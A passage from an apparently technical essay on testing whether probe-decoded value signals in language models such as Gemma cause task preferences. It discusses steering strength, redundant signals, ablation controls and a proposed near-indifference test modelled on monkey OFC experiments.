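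Gemma's replies also deteriorated abruptly as steering strength increased. When Gilg and colleagues steered every token while Gemma answered open-ended prompts, at most 4% of replies were incoherent at strengths up to 0.05, but 11% were incoherent at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. Even coherent replies could be abnormal. When asked to rate its willingness to do a task from 1 to 10, Gemma answered 0 at a strength of −0.05 and 12 at 0.05.

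Researchers can avoid pushing the signal outside its normal range by first measuring how much it varies. If the decoded values of liked and disliked tasks differ by 3 units, a push of 3 units or less along that direction is a better test than a push of 30, though it may still create an unusual combination of activity in other directions. Li and colleagues used a push of the normal size in their maze experiment, so their small effect is better evidence about ordinary behaviour than a large effect from a stronger push would be.

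### Redundant signals

A signal can cause a choice even if removing it has no effect, because the agent may have another copy. Suppose a model stores an option's value in two separate directions and its later layers use whichever signal is stronger. Removing either direction alone leaves the choice unchanged, but removing both destroys the preference. A researcher has to remove the two signals separately and then together to detect this redundancy.

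Redundancy can also weaken steering. If later layers average the two signals, pushing one by 2 units changes the average by only 1. If they discard a signal that differs from the other, the push may do nothing. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by pushing both signals together.

Removing part of a value signal may leave choices unchanged even if the model or brain has no second copy of it. Many choices depend only on which option has the higher value, so halving the signal for both options may not change their order. Values of 4 and 2 become 2 and 1, and the agent still chooses the first option. The loss would matter for options with values of 4 and 3.9, because a small amount of noise could then reverse the order. In Setogawa and colleagues' experiment, muscimol in monkeys' OFC disrupted choices mainly when the options were close in value. Removal experiments should therefore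 include many close choices.

A positive result needs a different control, because removing a direction may impair choices by damaging the model's ability to understand the options or follow instructions. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the model still describes the tasks correctly and solves unrelated problems, and by removing other directions, chosen so that the activations change by the same amount.

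### A near-indifference test for language models

Gilg and colleagues' experiments address four of the five conditions but do not test whether fluctuations in the probe's readout predict choices between options the model values almost equally. McGinty and Lupkin found this relation in monkeys by combining the activity of many OFC neurons. The test needs a different design in a language model because repeating a prompt produces essentially the same activations, and no probe can predict the random draw that then decides the answer. The experimenter therefore has to vary the prompt or let the model generate reasoning before it chooses.

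In one version of the test, the researcher could pick pairs of tasks with almost equal utilities and write, say, 40 neutral paraphrases of each pair. The model would get each paraphrase with the tasks in both orders, to separate a preference for a task from a preference for a position. For each prompt, the probe would score the two tasks separately, and the difference between the scores would be the predictor. The outcome would be the difference between the two answers' logits, averaged over both orders after matching each logit to its task. Using logits avoids the noise from sampling an answer.

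A researcher can count each paraphrase as a choice of the task with the higher logit, then calculate a choice probability for each pair of tasks and average over pairs, as in the monkey experiments. The difference between the probe's scores for the two tasks replaces a neuron's firing rate.

Rewording a prompt might change the offer slightly by making a task sound easier or more interesting. A text encoder could detect that change without access to the model's activations, so the probe would have to predict the choices better than an encoder fitted to the same utilities. Order effects pose a similar problem. If a model always picks the first task, a probe that detects position could predict its choices without reading value.

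Sampling a model's reasoning repeatedly is closer to running repeated trials with a monkey. The prompt stays the same, but random draws during the reasoning lead the model to choose A in some runs and B in others. The researcher could use the probe to score both tasks at several points in the reasoning and test whether the scores predict the final choice. They would first need to check that the probe works at these points, because a probe fitted at the end of a prompt may fail partway through the reasoning.

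Once the model has written that it would enjoy the story more, a probe that predicts its choice may only be detecting a decision already in the text. The researcher should therefore use activations from before the model states a preference, and compare the probe with a text encoder given the same unfinished reasoning. The researcher could also stop the model at that point and record the logits for an immediate answer, to see whether the probe detects a preference before the logits favor that choice.

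Even a perfect predictor of the model's current preference will be wrong about some sampled answers. If half the reasoning paths reach a point where A has a 70% chance of being chosen and the other half reach one where it has a 30% chance, the best possible accuracy is 70%, and a score of 65% is close to that limit. Researchers can estimate the limit by restarting the model many times from the same point and counting its choices.

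Suppose that, across reasoning paths, an increase of 0.2 in the decoded difference between A and B goes with an increase of 0.5 in the logit gap. As a final step, the researcher would steer the activations on the same pairs to raise the decoded difference by 0.2, then measure the gap again. If the gap grew by about 0.5, that would be strong evidence that the signal itself accounts for the relation. An increase of only 0.05 would suggest that most of the relation comes from something that normally accompanies the signal, or that the steering direction misses the part of the signal that the model uses. Repeating the test by steering along the signal pattern instead of the probe's weights would help separate these two explanations.
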